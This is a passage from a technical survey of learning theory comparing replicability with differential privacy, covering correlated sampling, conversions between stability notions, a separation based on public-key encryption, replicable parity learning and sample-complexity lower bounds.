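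The area under any density curve is 1, so on average one suitable point arrives per unit of time, however high the curve rises. The argument for finite lists still works if areas under the density curves replace ranges of u, so two parties whose distributions are at total variation distance η still disagree with probability at most 2η/(1 + η). The same scatter of points works for every possible sample, so neither research team needs to know the other's data.

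The method does need a common base distribution. Any event with probability zero under the base must have probability zero under the algorithm's output distribution on every dataset. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a base always exists if the data domain is countable, meaning that one can number its elements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In that case one can also number all datasets of size n as S₁, S₂, S₃, ..., and define

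μ = ½ · A(S₁) + ¼ · A(S₂) + ⅛ · A(S₃) + ...

If μ gives an event probability zero, so does every term in the sum. The density of A(S_i) relative to μ is at most 2^i. This bound is finite for each dataset but grows without limit as i increases, so the simpler list would not be enough. The base measure μ depends only on the algorithm, so both teams can agree on it before anyone collects data.

It follows that over a countable data domain, every ρ-TV-indistinguishable algorithm has a 2ρ/(1 + ρ)-replicable version that has the same output distribution on every dataset and needs no extra records. The outcome space can be uncountable, like the set of all yes/no classifiers on the integers. Bun and colleagues add that a (β, ε, δ)-one-way perfectly generalising algorithm is ρ-TV-indistinguishable with ρ = 4ε + 2δ + 2β. Together with subsampling and max-information, this converts approximate privacy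 to replicability with order n² records for any task with a countable data domain, under the same conditions on ε and δ as before.

Anything a computer stores is a finite string of bits, and there are only countably many of those, so the theorem covers all data in practice. But it only shows that the new algorithm exists. Running the algorithm would require the exact density of its output distribution relative to a mixture over all possible datasets.

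The same base distribution also lets us convert TV-indistinguishability directly to privacy in PAC learning. Kalavasis and colleagues run the learner on many blocks, couple the outputs through the Poisson process, and then privately select an output. This works for any ρ below 1, provided the learner fails with probability below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is one third at ρ = 0.5. The base must not depend on the dataset, because otherwise the coupling could reveal records, and the proof uses countability to meet this requirement. Kalavasis and colleagues conjecture that a modified version works for all domains.

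### Rounding to a grid

The Poisson method also works whenever the outcome space is countable, whatever the data look like, because there is always a base distribution that gives every output positive probability. Many estimation tasks can therefore use the method if their outputs are rounded to a countable set.

To estimate the probabilities of k items with a total error of about α, Bun and colleagues take a private estimate and round each probability to the nearest multiple of α/k, which adds at most α/2 to the sum of the k errors. They then apply correlated sampling to the rounded estimate. The rounded numbers may not add up to 1, so the last step moves them to the nearest valid set of probabilities. This step uses no data or fresh randomness, so identical results stay identical. For k = 100 and α = 0.1, the grid has about 10^300 points. The number of records needed doesn't depend on the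 size of the grid, so the grid can be as fine as the accuracy requires, and a finer grid only adds computing time.

Sometimes the right grid depends on the unknown distribution. In estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, Bun and colleagues measure the error relative to the distribution's own spread, which is unknown and may differ by direction. A grid that is fine enough for a wide distribution may be far too coarse for a narrow one. So they first estimate λ, the variance in the narrowest direction, to within a factor of 8 with a separate replicable algorithm. They then use a grid of width

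min(√λ, 1) · α/√d,

with the estimate in place of λ. To keep both grids finite, they assume known limits on the mean and on λ, but the number of records does not depend on those limits.

Rounding helps only if outputs close to an acceptable output are also acceptable. For example, in the task where all records equal x, an algorithm that returns x rounded to six decimal places fails.

### The case left open

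The remaining case has uncountably many possible records and outputs, no common base distribution, and no useful way to round. In 2023, Bun and colleagues listed as an open question whether every perfectly generalising algorithm has a replicable counterpart in general spaces. The same year, Kalavasis and colleagues described the corresponding question for TV-indistinguishability as unresolved. They added that it was unknown whether correlated sampling is possible in general spaces with any useful bound on disagreement. Blanc and colleagues (2025) assume that all domains are finite, so they do not address this case.

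A conversion may still be possible without a common base. Consider an algorithm that returns 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise returns its first record, which may be any real number. Every real number has a positive probability of being returned on some dataset, but a base distribution can give positive probability to only countably many numbers, so there is no common base. Yet the algorithm is already 0.01-replicable if the shared coins decide whether it returns 0. Kalavasis and colleagues observe that most known replicable algorithms likewise make only random choices whose distribution does not depend on the sample, such as the offset of a grid, so they never need correlated sampling.

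Bun and colleagues suggest that a problem called list heavy-hitters might separate the notions. Each record is a list of at most L items from some universe Ω. At least one item appears on a random list with probability η or more, and the algorithm must return an item that appears with probability at least a fixed fraction of η. In their application the items are classifiers and L can be exponential in the number of training examples, so it matters a great deal whether the number of records needed grows with L or with log L.

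Under approximate privacy, the number of lists needed grows only with log L, whatever the size of the universe. One can apply the exponential mechanism to the items that occur in the lists, using their counts as scores, and add a default option for datasets in which no item is common. Changing one list can introduce at most L new items, each with a count of 1. The probability of selecting any of these new items is below δ once the number of lists is of order log(L/δ)/(εη).

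For a finite universe, Bun and colleagues also give a replicable algorithm, whose cost grows like log² L:

1. Collect all items that occur in a first batch of lists.
2. Estimate how often each of them appears, using a second batch.
3. Use the shared coins to pick a random threshold and a random order of Ω.
4. Return the first item in that order whose frequency is above the threshold.

The random order is essential. Suppose the items are real numbers, and 1,000 of them have frequencies spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, with smaller numbers rarer. Let the threshold be 0.5 and the second batch contain 10,000 lists. If the algorithm returned the smallest number whose frequency was above the threshold, it would always pick a borderline one, and two runs would usually disagree. In a random order, each of the roughly 500 numbers with frequencies above the threshold is equally likely to come first.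 Only about 11 numbers pass in one run but not the other, so the runs disagree about 2% of the time.

In a countable universe, one can give each item an independent random label and return the eligible item with the smallest label. This fails for the real numbers, because independent labels for uncountably many items do not form a measurable function, so the output's probabilities would not be well defined. An older method by Impagliazzo and colleagues works in any universe. It finds all the common items and makes the whole set agree between runs, but the number of samples it needs is polynomial in L. In the version by Kalavasis and colleagues, picking one of L positions at random from each list reduces an item's frequency from η to η/L, and the number of lists needed then grows roughly like L³.

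If no replicable algorithm can do much better, list heavy-hitters needs exponentially more samples under replicability than under privacy. Such a gap could occur only when the universe Ω is uncountable. When Ω is countable, there are only countably many finite lists, so the theorem for countable data domains applies and the replicable algorithm needs at most about the square of the private algorithm's sample size.

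## Which conversions can be computed efficiently?

A conversion that needs few records may still be too slow to use. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input and in parameters such as 1/ρ. Bun and colleagues show that all their conversions are efficient by this standard except the one from perfect generalisation to replicability.

| Conversion | What it has to compute | Efficient? |
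|---|---|---|
| Replicability to differential privacy | one run per block, then a noisy vote | yes |
| Differential privacy to max-information | one run on a random subsample | yes |
| Max-information to one-way perfect generalisation | nothing, since the algorithm stays the same | yes |
| Replicability to perfect generalisation | one run per block, then a random choice among a few candidates | yes |
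| One-way perfect generalisation to replicability | correlated sampling from the output distribution | not in general |

On average, correlated sampling reads as many entries of its shared list as there are possible outputs. If the output is a string of 1,000 bits, that is 2^1000, or about 10^301, entries. For each entry, it also needs the probability of one particular output on the given dataset. Running the algorithm many times gives a good estimate of this probability for common outputs, but an output with probability 2^(−1000) will almost certainly never appear.

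Neither problem arises when the algorithm has only a few possible outputs. For a yes/no decision, one can run the algorithm many times, estimate how often it outputs "yes", and output "yes" if the estimate exceeds a shared random threshold.

Designing a replicable algorithm directly also avoids the slow step. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) does this for testing the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution. Its test runs in polynomial time, unlike the earlier one that Bun and colleagues derived from a private test. The paper attributes the earlier test's slowness to the reduction. But a test has only two outputs, so correlated sampling should be quick, and any unavoidable slowness would have to come from the private test itself.

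For large outcome spaces, every conversion from privacy to replicability that uses correlated sampling is slow, and so is the general method for lowering δ. Bun and colleagues use cryptography to show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can convert privacy to replicability for every task, even with a better form of correlated sampling.

### A task that is easy privately and hard replicably

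In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Encryption of a single bit must be randomized to be secure, so 0 and 1 each have a huge number of possible encryptions, called ciphertexts. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than random guessing at determining which bit a ciphertext encrypts.

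The proof also needs the encryption scheme to let anyone check whether a string is a valid ciphertext and rerandomise a ciphertext. Rerandomising means turning a ciphertext into a uniformly random encryption of the same bit without learning the bit.

In the task, every record is an encryption of the same unknown bit b under a known public key. An output is acceptable if it is any encryption of b. Simply returning the first record would solve the task, but it would publish somebody's record. The private algorithm works like this:

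1. Discard any invalid ciphertexts.
2. Add k = 1/ε encryptions of 0 and k encryptions of 1.
3. Pick one ciphertext at random from the enlarged dataset.
4. Rerandomise it and return the result.

After rerandomising, the output depends only on which bit the chosen ciphertext hides. Because of the padding, changing one record changes the probability of either bit by a factor of at most (k + 1)/k = 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is less than e^ε, the algorithm is (ε, 0)-differentially private. It returns a wrong answer only if it picks one of the k added encryptions of the other bit. With m records, this happens with probability k/(m + 2k), which is about 1% for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 records.

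On the distributions in this task, the algorithm also has exactly the same output distribution on every sample, because every sample consists of m encryptions of the same bit. It therefore satisfies the strongest form of perfect generalisation on these distributions. Replicability adds only the requirement that two runs with the same coins output the same ciphertext.

But an efficient algorithm that did this would break the encryption. For most strings of coins, it would have one canonical ciphertext for samples that hide 0 and another for samples that hide 1. The two must differ if both are correct, since no ciphertext encrypts both bits. An attacker who wants to know which bit a ciphertext c hides can therefore do the following:

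1. Encrypt 0 with the public key, and rerandomise the result m times to get a sample that hides 0.
2. Rerandomise c in the same way to get a sample that hides the unknown bit.
3. Run the replicable algorithm on both samples with the same coins.
4. Guess 0 if the two outputs are identical, and 1 otherwise.

If c hides 0, both samples come from the same distribution, so the outputs differ with probability at most ρ. If c hides 1, the outputs can be identical only if at least one is wrong, which happens with probability at most 2β. With ρ = β = 0.01, the attacker correctly identifies a random bit at least 98.5% of the time. Bun and colleagues conclude that, if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm for this task can have both ρ < 1/4 and β < 1/8.

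This is consistent with the statistical equivalence, which ignores running time. An algorithm with unlimited time could decrypt all the records by brute force, compare the share of ones with a random threshold, and return a fixed encryption of the resulting bit.

### An encryption scheme that fits

The Goldwasser–Micali scheme of 1982 has the required properties. The secret key is a pair of large primes p and q. The public key contains their product N and a number x that is not a square modulo p or modulo q. To encrypt a bit b, one picks a random u that shares no factor with N and computes

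u² · x^b mod N.

Encryptions of 0 are therefore squares modulo N, and encryptions of 1 are not. Multiplying a ciphertext by a random square rerandomises it without changing the encrypted bit, because the product is a square exactly when the ciphertext is.

As a toy example, let p = 7, q = 11, N = 77 and x = 6. With u = 10, the encryption of 0 is 100 mod 77 = 23, and the encryption of 1 is 6 · 23 mod 77 = 61. Multiplying 61 by 3² gives 549 mod 77 = 10, which is another encryption of 1. Anyone who knows the factor 7 can decrypt a ciphertext by checking whether its remainder modulo 7 is one of the non-zero squares 1, 2 and 4. The ciphertext 23 leaves remainder 2, so it encrypts 0, while 61 and 10 leave remainders 5 and 3, so they encrypt 1.

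The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish these squares from these non-squares without knowing p and q. This is the quadratic residuosity assumption, and a fast method for factoring N would refute it.

Bun and colleagues' published check for valid ciphertexts needs a small repair. It accepts every number that shares no factor with N, including numbers that are squares modulo one prime factor of N but not the other. Rerandomising such a number never gives a genuine encryption of either bit, so its presence in the dataset would be visible in the output. Also requiring the Jacobi symbol to be 1 excludes these numbers, and anyone can compute the symbol without knowing the primes.

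### What if one-way functions do not exist?

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on most random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

Bun and colleagues prove that correlated sampling is efficient if one-way functions do not exist. Their method treats a randomised algorithm on a fixed dataset as a function from m random bits to an output, and samples from the distribution of that output with an error of order ν. Two parties who use the method on distributions at total variation distance η disagree with probability of order η + ν. The running time is polynomial in 1/ν, m and the length of the output.

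The simplest case is a distribution that is uniform over 2^ℓ strings. The parties share a hash function H, which maps each string to a random-looking value of ℓ + k bits, and a random target u of the same length. Each party looks for one of its outputs y = C(r) with H(y) = u by inverting the function that maps coins r to H(C(r)). If there is no such output, both parties try a new hash function and a new target.

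For example, suppose 2^50 of the 2^1000 possible strings are outputs, and k = 10. The hash values are then 60 bits long, and about one target in 1,000 has a matching output. Each party needs about 1,000 attempts, compared with 2^1000 list entries in ordinary correlated sampling. Except in rare cases where two outputs match the same target, two parties with slightly different sets of outputs disagree only if they reach a target that matches an output in just one set.

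When some outputs are more likely than others, the parties also share a random level ℓ and accept an output only if its probability is roughly 2^(−ℓ). To estimate the probability of an output y, a party estimates how many coin strings lead to y. It applies a second hash function H₂ to the coins and runs the inverter for many random values v, each time looking for coins r that satisfy both H(C(r)) = u and H₂(r) = v. The more coin strings lead to y, the more often the inverter succeeds.

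The boundaries between levels shift by a shared random factor between 1 and 2. Two parties with slightly different estimates are therefore unlikely to put an output on different levels, and each output has the right probability on average over the shifts. For example, an output with probability 0.75 · 2^(−j) falls on level j for half of the shifts, where the sampler treats its probability as 2^(−j), and on level j + 1 for the other half, where the sampler treats it as 2^(−j−1). The average is 0.75 · 2^(−j).

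Some cryptographic assumption is therefore unavoidable. An unconditional proof that private algorithms cannot be efficiently converted into replicable ones would also prove that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP.

### The gap between the two assumptions

The separation uses public-key encryption, while the converse shows only that one-way functions are necessary for a separation. Public-key encryption implies one-way functions, but nobody knows how to build it from one-way functions alone, so it is unclear whether one-way functions are enough for a separation. Bun and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023, and *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) still describes it as open.

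*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* states the 2023 result more strongly, as a separation for PAC learning that assumes only one-way functions. However, the published proof covers the task of producing a ciphertext and assumes rerandomisable public-key encryption.

Secret-key encryption can be built from any one-way function, but it cannot easily replace public-key encryption here. The private algorithm has to add encryptions of both bits, and the attacker has to rerandomise ciphertexts without the secret key. If a secret-key scheme allowed this, it would already be a public-key scheme, because its owner could publish one encryption of each bit and anyone could then encrypt by rerandomising the right one.

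### Online learning and one-way sequences

Private PAC learning requires finite Littlestone dimension, which is also the condition for replicable PAC learning and for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* shows that the equivalence between replicable and online learning also fails when the learners must run efficiently.

The proof uses a class that Blum constructed in 1994 from one-way functions. The class consists of long sequences of strings, and each string has a label of 0 or 1. Given one string, computing any later string in the sequence and its label is easy, but computing earlier ones is infeasible. If the examples arrive in reverse order, an efficient online learner can't predict each new label noticeably better than by guessing.

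A PAC learner instead receives a random sample of n examples. It can find the earliest string in the sample and predict every label after it, which leaves only about 1/n of the population uncovered. This learner is not replicable, because the earliest string changes from sample to sample. The 2024 paper gives a replicable learner that finds a string close to the beginning and predicts forward from there, using polynomially many samples and steps.

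The opposite conversion, from efficient online learners to efficient replicable ones, also fails under stronger cryptographic assumptions. The paper cites a 2024 result by Bun and colleagues that some class has an efficient online learner but no efficient private PAC learner. The vote across blocks efficiently turns replicable learners into private ones, so that class can't have an efficient replicable learner either.

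### Statistical queries and parities

In the statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner asks for the population average of some function of a record and receives an answer accurate to within a small tolerance. It never sees individual records. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that rounding each estimated average, as in the coin example, makes any efficient algorithm of this kind replicable.

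Researchers turned to parities to find out whether efficient replicable learning goes further than this. A parity function takes a d-bit string x and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. This equals ⟨z, x⟩ mod 2, where z marks the subset. Statistical queries are of little use here, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so averages over uniformly random strings give almost no information about which parity is correct. Learning from individual examples is easy, however, because each labelled example is a linear equation in z, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

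If the strings are uniformly random, slightly more than d examples usually determine z. Two runs then find the same z, so Gaussian elimination is replicable for this distribution, as Impagliazzo and colleagues observed. But the definition requires replicability for every distribution.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* extends the result to distributions for which a decision tree can compute a string's probability by checking at most ℓ of its bits. Within each leaf, the remaining bits are uniformly random, so the algorithm learns the tree replicably and then runs the uniform learner in every leaf. The number of samples and the running time grow like a polynomial in d raised to the power ℓ, so the method is efficient for constant ℓ but exponential in the worst case. It also requires either a monotone distribution, in which turning a 0 into a 1 never makes a string less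 likely, or the ability to request samples with some bits fixed.

### A replicable learner for parities

Noivirt and colleagues give the first efficient replicable PAC learner, over all distributions, for a class that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn efficiently.

Rare examples can change the result of Gaussian elimination. Suppose nearly all examples lie in a subspace V, and a single vector u outside V has probability 1/m. A sample of m examples misses u about 37% of the time, so two samples span different subspaces about 47% of the time. Changing the sample size helps with this distribution, but Noivirt and colleagues construct one that causes this problem at every sample size up to 2^(√d − 1). It has √d groups of vectors, each group half as likely as the one before, so at each of these sample sizes some group contains √d vectors that are each expected to appear about once. The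 chance that two samples contain the same vectors from that group falls exponentially with √d.

The solution is to ignore directions that only a few examples support. Noivirt and colleagues measure this support with stable partition, a procedure that Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2024) developed in *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra* for solving linear equations privately. It goes through the vectors in order and keeps each one that is linearly independent of those already kept. It then sets this group aside and repeats the process on the remaining vectors until none are left. The groups span at most d different subspaces, each contained in the one before. Adding or removing one vector changes the number of groups that span any given subspace by at most 1.

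Suppose V has dimension 10, and 10,000 examples are spread evenly over it, with u appearing about once. Most of the roughly 1,000 groups then span V. Each occurrence of u gives one group that spans the larger space containing both V and u, so there are usually between 0 and 3 such groups. The replicable algorithm draws a random threshold between 0 and 500, shared between runs, discards subspaces with fewer groups than the threshold, and returns the largest remaining subspace. Two runs both return V unless the threshold is very low, and they disagree about 0.2% of the time.

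For an arbitrary distribution, Noivirt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the counts in two independent samples of size m differ by at most order √m, uniformly over all subspaces. The range of thresholds has to be long compared with d · √m/ρ, so that the threshold rarely falls between the two samples' counts for a subspace. The examples outside the returned subspace belong to groups that span larger, discarded subspaces. There are at most d of these subspaces, each has fewer groups than the threshold, and each group contains at most d vectors. The algorithm therefore misses at most d² times the threshold, or about d³ · √m/ρ examples. If the returned subspace may miss at most a fraction α of the examples, m has to be of order d⁶/(ρ²α²), up to a logarithm.

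To learn a parity, the algorithm attaches each label to its string as an extra coordinate and finds a replicable subspace of the resulting vectors. It then uses the shared coins to pick one of the parities that fit every example in the subspace. Two runs with the same subspace have the same set of fitting parities, so they pick the same one. If the subspace contains the vector (0, ..., 0, 1), no parity fits, since every parity gives the all-zero string the label 0. Both runs then report failure. The learner is ρ-replicable for every distribution, including those with inconsistent labels, and if some parity produces all the labels, it has error at most α except with probability β. It needs

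O( d⁶ · log(1/ρ)/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α )

examples and O(m²d³) steps.

These bounds are polynomial but far from practical. For d = 20, ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.12, the constants in the proof require more than 10^15 examples, although there are only about a million strings of 20 bits. Noivirt and colleagues ran an experiment with d = 20, at most 1,000 examples and a correspondingly smaller threshold. Gaussian elimination had nearly perfect accuracy, but two runs returned the same parity only 20% to 30% of the time. Two runs of the replicable learner gave the same output about 90% of the time at the larger sample sizes, below the 95% required for ρ = 0.05. Its accuracy was about 88%.

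The algorithm requires noiseless labels. An efficient algorithm that tolerates noise is unlikely, because agnostic learning of parities is NP-hard and cryptographers conjecture that learning parities is infeasible even when the label noise is random.

### Pure privacy

The encryption barrier also applies when the starting algorithm is purely private, because the private algorithm for the ciphertext task is purely private. For PAC learning, however, *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* gives a conversion from pure privacy to replicability. Its running time is polynomial in the accuracy, confidence and replicability parameters, but exponential in the representation dimension, which measures how many samples are needed to learn a class under pure privacy.

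Parities lead to a limit in the other direction, from replicability to pure privacy. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) gave an efficient purely private learner for parities. The learner gives up immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it keeps each example with probability ε/4, solves the resulting equations and returns a random solution, or gives up if there is none. Adding an equation leaves the set of solutions unchanged, halves it or empties it, so it at most doubles the probability of returning any particular parity. The learner rarely uses any given example, so that example has little overall effect.

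This approach needs on the order of d · log(1/β)/(εα) examples to reduce the failure probability to β. The replicable learner's bound also has a term with log(1/β), but that term does not contain d.

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows that the sample size of an efficient purely private learner for parities must grow faster than log(1/β)/(εα), unless RP = NP, meaning that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a learner fails with probability 10^(−24). By group privacy, even if an adversary corrupts 500 records, this probability rises by a factor of at most e^50, to about 0.5%. A purely private learner that reaches a tiny failure probability β with few examples must therefore also work when a sizeable fraction of its examples is corrupt. For parities, an efficient learner that did this would solve an NP-hard problem.

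Noivirt and colleagues combine this bound with their own learner to show that, assuming RP ≠ NP, no efficient general procedure can turn every efficient replicable learner into an efficient purely private one with the same dependence on β. This holds even if the procedure only has to work for classes that have efficient purely private learners. The result doesn't rule out a conversion that increases the number of samples by some factor. For parities, the 2008 learner shows that a factor of about d is enough.

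## How many more samples does replicability need than privacy?

If computing time doesn't matter, any private algorithm with a finite outcome space can be converted into a replicable one that needs roughly the square of the original sample size. Bun and colleagues prove that for some tasks, any replicable algorithm needs that many samples. For other tasks, an algorithm designed to be replicable needs far fewer samples than a converted one.

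### Estimating many coins at once

Suppose each record contains one flip of each of d independent coins, written as 1 or −1. Coin j has an unknown average p_j, and the algorithm must estimate all d averages to within a fixed accuracy α, such as 0.01.

| Requirement | Records needed, ignoring constants and (in the last two rows) logarithms |
|---|---|
| No stability | log d |
| Approximate differential privacy | √d |
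| Perfect generalisation or replicability | d |

Without a stability requirement, the sample means are good enough. After m records, each mean is off by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−mα²/2), so m only has to grow like log d for all d means to be within α. With a million coins and α = 0.1, 4,000 records achieve this with probability more than 99%.

Changing one record moves the vector of sample means by a Euclidean distance of at most 2√d/m. Adding Gaussian noise of about this size, times a factor that depends on ε and δ, to every mean makes the result differentially private. The noise is small enough once m is of order √d. The general conversion squares the sample size, so it gives a replicable algorithm that uses about d records.

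To prove that d is also necessary, Bun and colleagues adapt fingerprinting, a method that earlier papers had used to prove the √d bound for privacy. Let a_j be the algorithm's estimate for coin j, and S_ij the flip of coin j in record i. The proof draws each p_j uniformly between −1 and 1 and considers

Z = Σ_j a_j · Σ_i (S_ij − p_j).

The inner sum is the sample's chance surplus of heads or tails for coin j. Z is large if the estimates a_j tend in the same direction as these surpluses. Let Z′ be Z with the same estimates, but with the flips of a fresh sample in place of S_ij.

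If the algorithm returns the sample means, coin j contributes 1 − p_j² to Z on average, which comes to 2/3 when p_j is random. So Z averages 2d/3 however many records there are. More records make each estimate less sensitive to any one flip, but there are also more flips for it to follow. The average of Z′ is 0, and its standard deviation is about √(2dm/15). For a million coins, this gives:

| Records m | Average of Z | Standard deviation of Z′ | Ratio |
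|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 667,000 | 23,000 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 365,000 | 1.8 |
| 100,000,000 | 667,000 | 3,650,000 | 0.18 |

With 4,000 records, anyone who knows the true averages can tell whether the output came from a given sample. Perfect generalisation does not allow this, so m must be large enough for the random variation in Z′ to hide the correlation.

The proof for an arbitrary accurate algorithm has three parts:

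1. The average of |Z| is at least d/10. The fingerprinting lemma states that, for any estimate between −1 and 1, a coin's average contribution to Z plus twice the average distance between the estimate and the sample mean is at least 1/3. An accurate estimate is close to the sample mean, so the second part is at most 0.12 per coin and the contribution to Z is at least 0.21.
2. The average of |Z′| is at most 2√(dm), because Z′ is a sum of dm uncorrelated terms with mean zero.
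3. If the algorithm is (1/m³, 1, 1/m³)-perfectly generalising, the average of |Z| is at most e² times the average of |Z′|, plus 8d/m².

Therefore

d/10 ≤ 2e² · √(dm) + 8d/m²,

which means that m is at least of order d. The constant is tiny, since the inequality only forces m to be above roughly d/22,000, so the result is really about the rate of growth.

### Why √d is enough for privacy

Differential privacy only has to hide one record at a time. Z is the sum of m contributions, one from each record, so the average contribution is at least d/(10m). If we replace record i before running the algorithm, the output's correlation with the old record i has mean zero and typical size √d. Privacy makes the outputs with and without this replacement hard to tell apart, so d/m can be at most of order √d, and m must be at least of order √d.

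In the example with a million coins and 4,000 records, a single record contributes about 167 to Z on average, which is less than the random variation of about 365 for an absent record. No single record therefore stands out, although the whole sample does, by 29 standard deviations.

### Why the proof needs perfect generalisation

The argument cannot be applied directly to a replicable algorithm, although that would be simpler. Two runs with shared coins return the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ, so Z and Z′ have nearly the same distribution. But |Z| can be as large as 2dm, so the rare disagreements can change the average of Z by an amount of order ρdm, which is more than d/10 unless ρ is below about 1/m. Reducing ρ to that level would multiply the number of records by about m², which lowers the required ρ again, so repeating the reduction never makes ρ small enough.

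Bun and colleagues instead convert the replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalising one, which multiplies the sample size by only a power of log m, even for an additive error of 1/m³. The remaining factor of e² changes only the constant. This gives a lower bound of d samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any 0.0001-replicable algorithm that estimates every coin's bias to within 0.01 with probability 0.999.

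Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, found a direct proof that also gives the dependence on α and ρ. They show that the task takes

d/(α²ρ²)

records, up to logarithms. Their proof is geometric. Fix the algorithm's coins, and think of the possible averages (p_1, ..., p_d) as points in a cube. Group the points into cells, so that all points in a cell have the same canonical output. Where two cells meet, neither output is canonical, so two runs often disagree. With m records, no algorithm can reliably distinguish two points less than about 1/√m apart, so disagreement is common in a strip of that width along every boundary.

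Accuracy keeps the cells small, since every point in a cell must be within α of the same output in each coordinate. A ball has the least surface area for its volume (the isoperimetric inequality), so a cell this small has surface area at least of order √d/α times its volume. The strips therefore cover a fraction of about √d/(α√m) of the cube. This fraction can be at most of order ρ, which gives the bound.

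This all assumes that the d questions are fixed in advance. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if each new problem may depend on earlier answers, k problems that need n records each can require on the order of nk² records in total, compared with about nk when the problems are fixed from the start. An algorithm given all the problems at once can make its disagreements happen together. If it must answer each problem before it receives the next, the disagreements are independent, and each must have probability of order 1/k. Privacy has no such gap, because its standard bound for repeated analyses also covers questions that depend on earlier answers.

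### Learning with noisy labels

The coin problem also gives a lower bound for agnostic PAC learning, where there may be no rule that fits the labels perfectly. Bun and colleagues show that for every class of VC dimension d, a replicable agnostic learner needs about d² examples to get within 0.01 of the best rule's error.

The proof first changes the task from estimating the averages to guessing which side each coin favours. Each mistake counts in proportion to the coin's bias, so a wrong guess about a nearly fair coin adds almost nothing to the total error. A version of the fingerprinting argument shows that a replicable algorithm still needs about d records for this easier task.

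An agnostic learner can solve this task. By the definition of VC dimension, there are points x_1, ..., x_d that the rules in H can label in every possible way. The reduction works as follows:

1. Pick one of the d points at random, say x_j, and label it with a flip of coin j that has not yet served as a label.
2. Repeat this until there are enough labelled examples, and give them to the learner.
3. Use the label that the learned rule gives to x_j as the guess for coin j.

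The best rule in H labels every point with the side its coin favours, so a learner with nearly the smallest possible error guesses well. The points are chosen using the shared randomness, so the guesses are almost as replicable as the learner. Since m records contain md flips, they provide nearly md labelled examples. A learner that needed far fewer than d² examples would therefore solve the coin task with far fewer than d records, which is impossible.

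By comparison, a private agnostic learner for a finite class needs on the order of

log|H| · (1/(αε) + 1/α²)

examples. If H contains all 2^d ways to label d points, log₂|H| and the VC dimension are both d. For constant α and ε, private learning then takes about d examples and replicable learning about d². The general conversion also gives log²|H|, so for such classes nothing can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors, at least at constant accuracy. How the lower bound should depend on α was left open.

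The bound is weak for classes with a small VC dimension. Threshold functions, for example, have VC dimension 1, but no replicable algorithm can learn them over an infinite domain.

### Learning with perfect labels

In the realizable case, where some rule in H produces all the labels, ordinary and private learners need a number of examples proportional to 1/α. Converting a private learner to a replicable one squares this to 1/α². Bun and colleagues avoid the loss with a direct algorithm, which uses

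O( (log²|H| + log(1/(ρβ))) · log³(1/ρ) / (αρ²) )

examples. At α = 0.01, a factor of 1/α instead of 1/α² means a hundred times fewer examples.

The core of the algorithm applies the random-order method for list heavy-hitters to rules. It goes through the rules in random order and returns the first one whose error on the sample is under a shared random threshold below α. The probability that two runs disagree is the share of rules that pass in only one run, among those that pass in at least one. A further step runs the core procedure many times to improve the dependence on ρ.

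That share is small for most thresholds. Suppose we divide the range of errors into narrow bands and call a band bad if it contains many rules compared with the number below it. Counting up from the lowest error, each bad band multiplies the number of rules by at least a fixed factor, and the total cannot exceed |H|. With a million rules, at most 144 bands can each increase the count by 10% or more. So if the number of bands is a large multiple of log|H|, a random threshold rarely falls in a bad one.

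The sample has to be large enough to measure errors to within the width of a band, which is about α/log|H| for constant ρ. An error rate of about α, measured on m examples, has a standard deviation of about √(α/m). Setting this equal to the width gives m of order log²|H|/α. In the agnostic case, the error rates may be near 1/2, where the standard deviation is about 1/√m, so m is of order log²|H|/α².

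### Does the size of the class matter more under replicability?

The direct algorithm has the right dependence on α, but its bound grows like log²|H|, while private learning needs only log|H|. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, show that at least part of this difference is unavoidable. They construct classes for which any replicable learner needs, up to logarithms,

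(log|H|)^(3/2)/α

examples. Since the private learner's requirement is linear in log|H|, there is indeed a gap between private and replicable learning, even with perfect labels. It is a factor of at least √log|H| and at most log|H|, ignoring smaller logarithms.

The domain consists of d circles with q points each. A rule labels half of every circle 1 and the other half 0, so it is determined by where the half labelled 1 starts on each circle. The examples are uniformly random points.

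A rough calculation shows where the power 3/2 comes from. With the coins fixed, all the rules that lead to the same canonical output lie in a kind of ball in d dimensions, because keeping the error below α limits the total difference between their starting points and those of the output to about αqd steps. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a typical rule is only about αq steps from the surface. Moving every starting point by −1, 0 or 1 at random changes the total distance from the centre by about √d, since most of the moves cancel. If αq is much smaller than √d, the move often takes the rule out of the ball, and the canonical output has to change.

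However, the sample may contain little evidence of the move. Each circle receives about m/d examples, so if q is a large multiple of m/d, there is usually no example at the few points whose labels changed. An algorithm cannot reliably change its output in response to a move that is not reflected in its sample, so αq must be at least of order √d. With q of order m/d, this means m must be at least of order d^(3/2)/α. The full proof covers sets of rules of any shape. It uses the eigenvalues of a graph that connects neighbouring rules to show that any set that random moves rarely leave must be very large.

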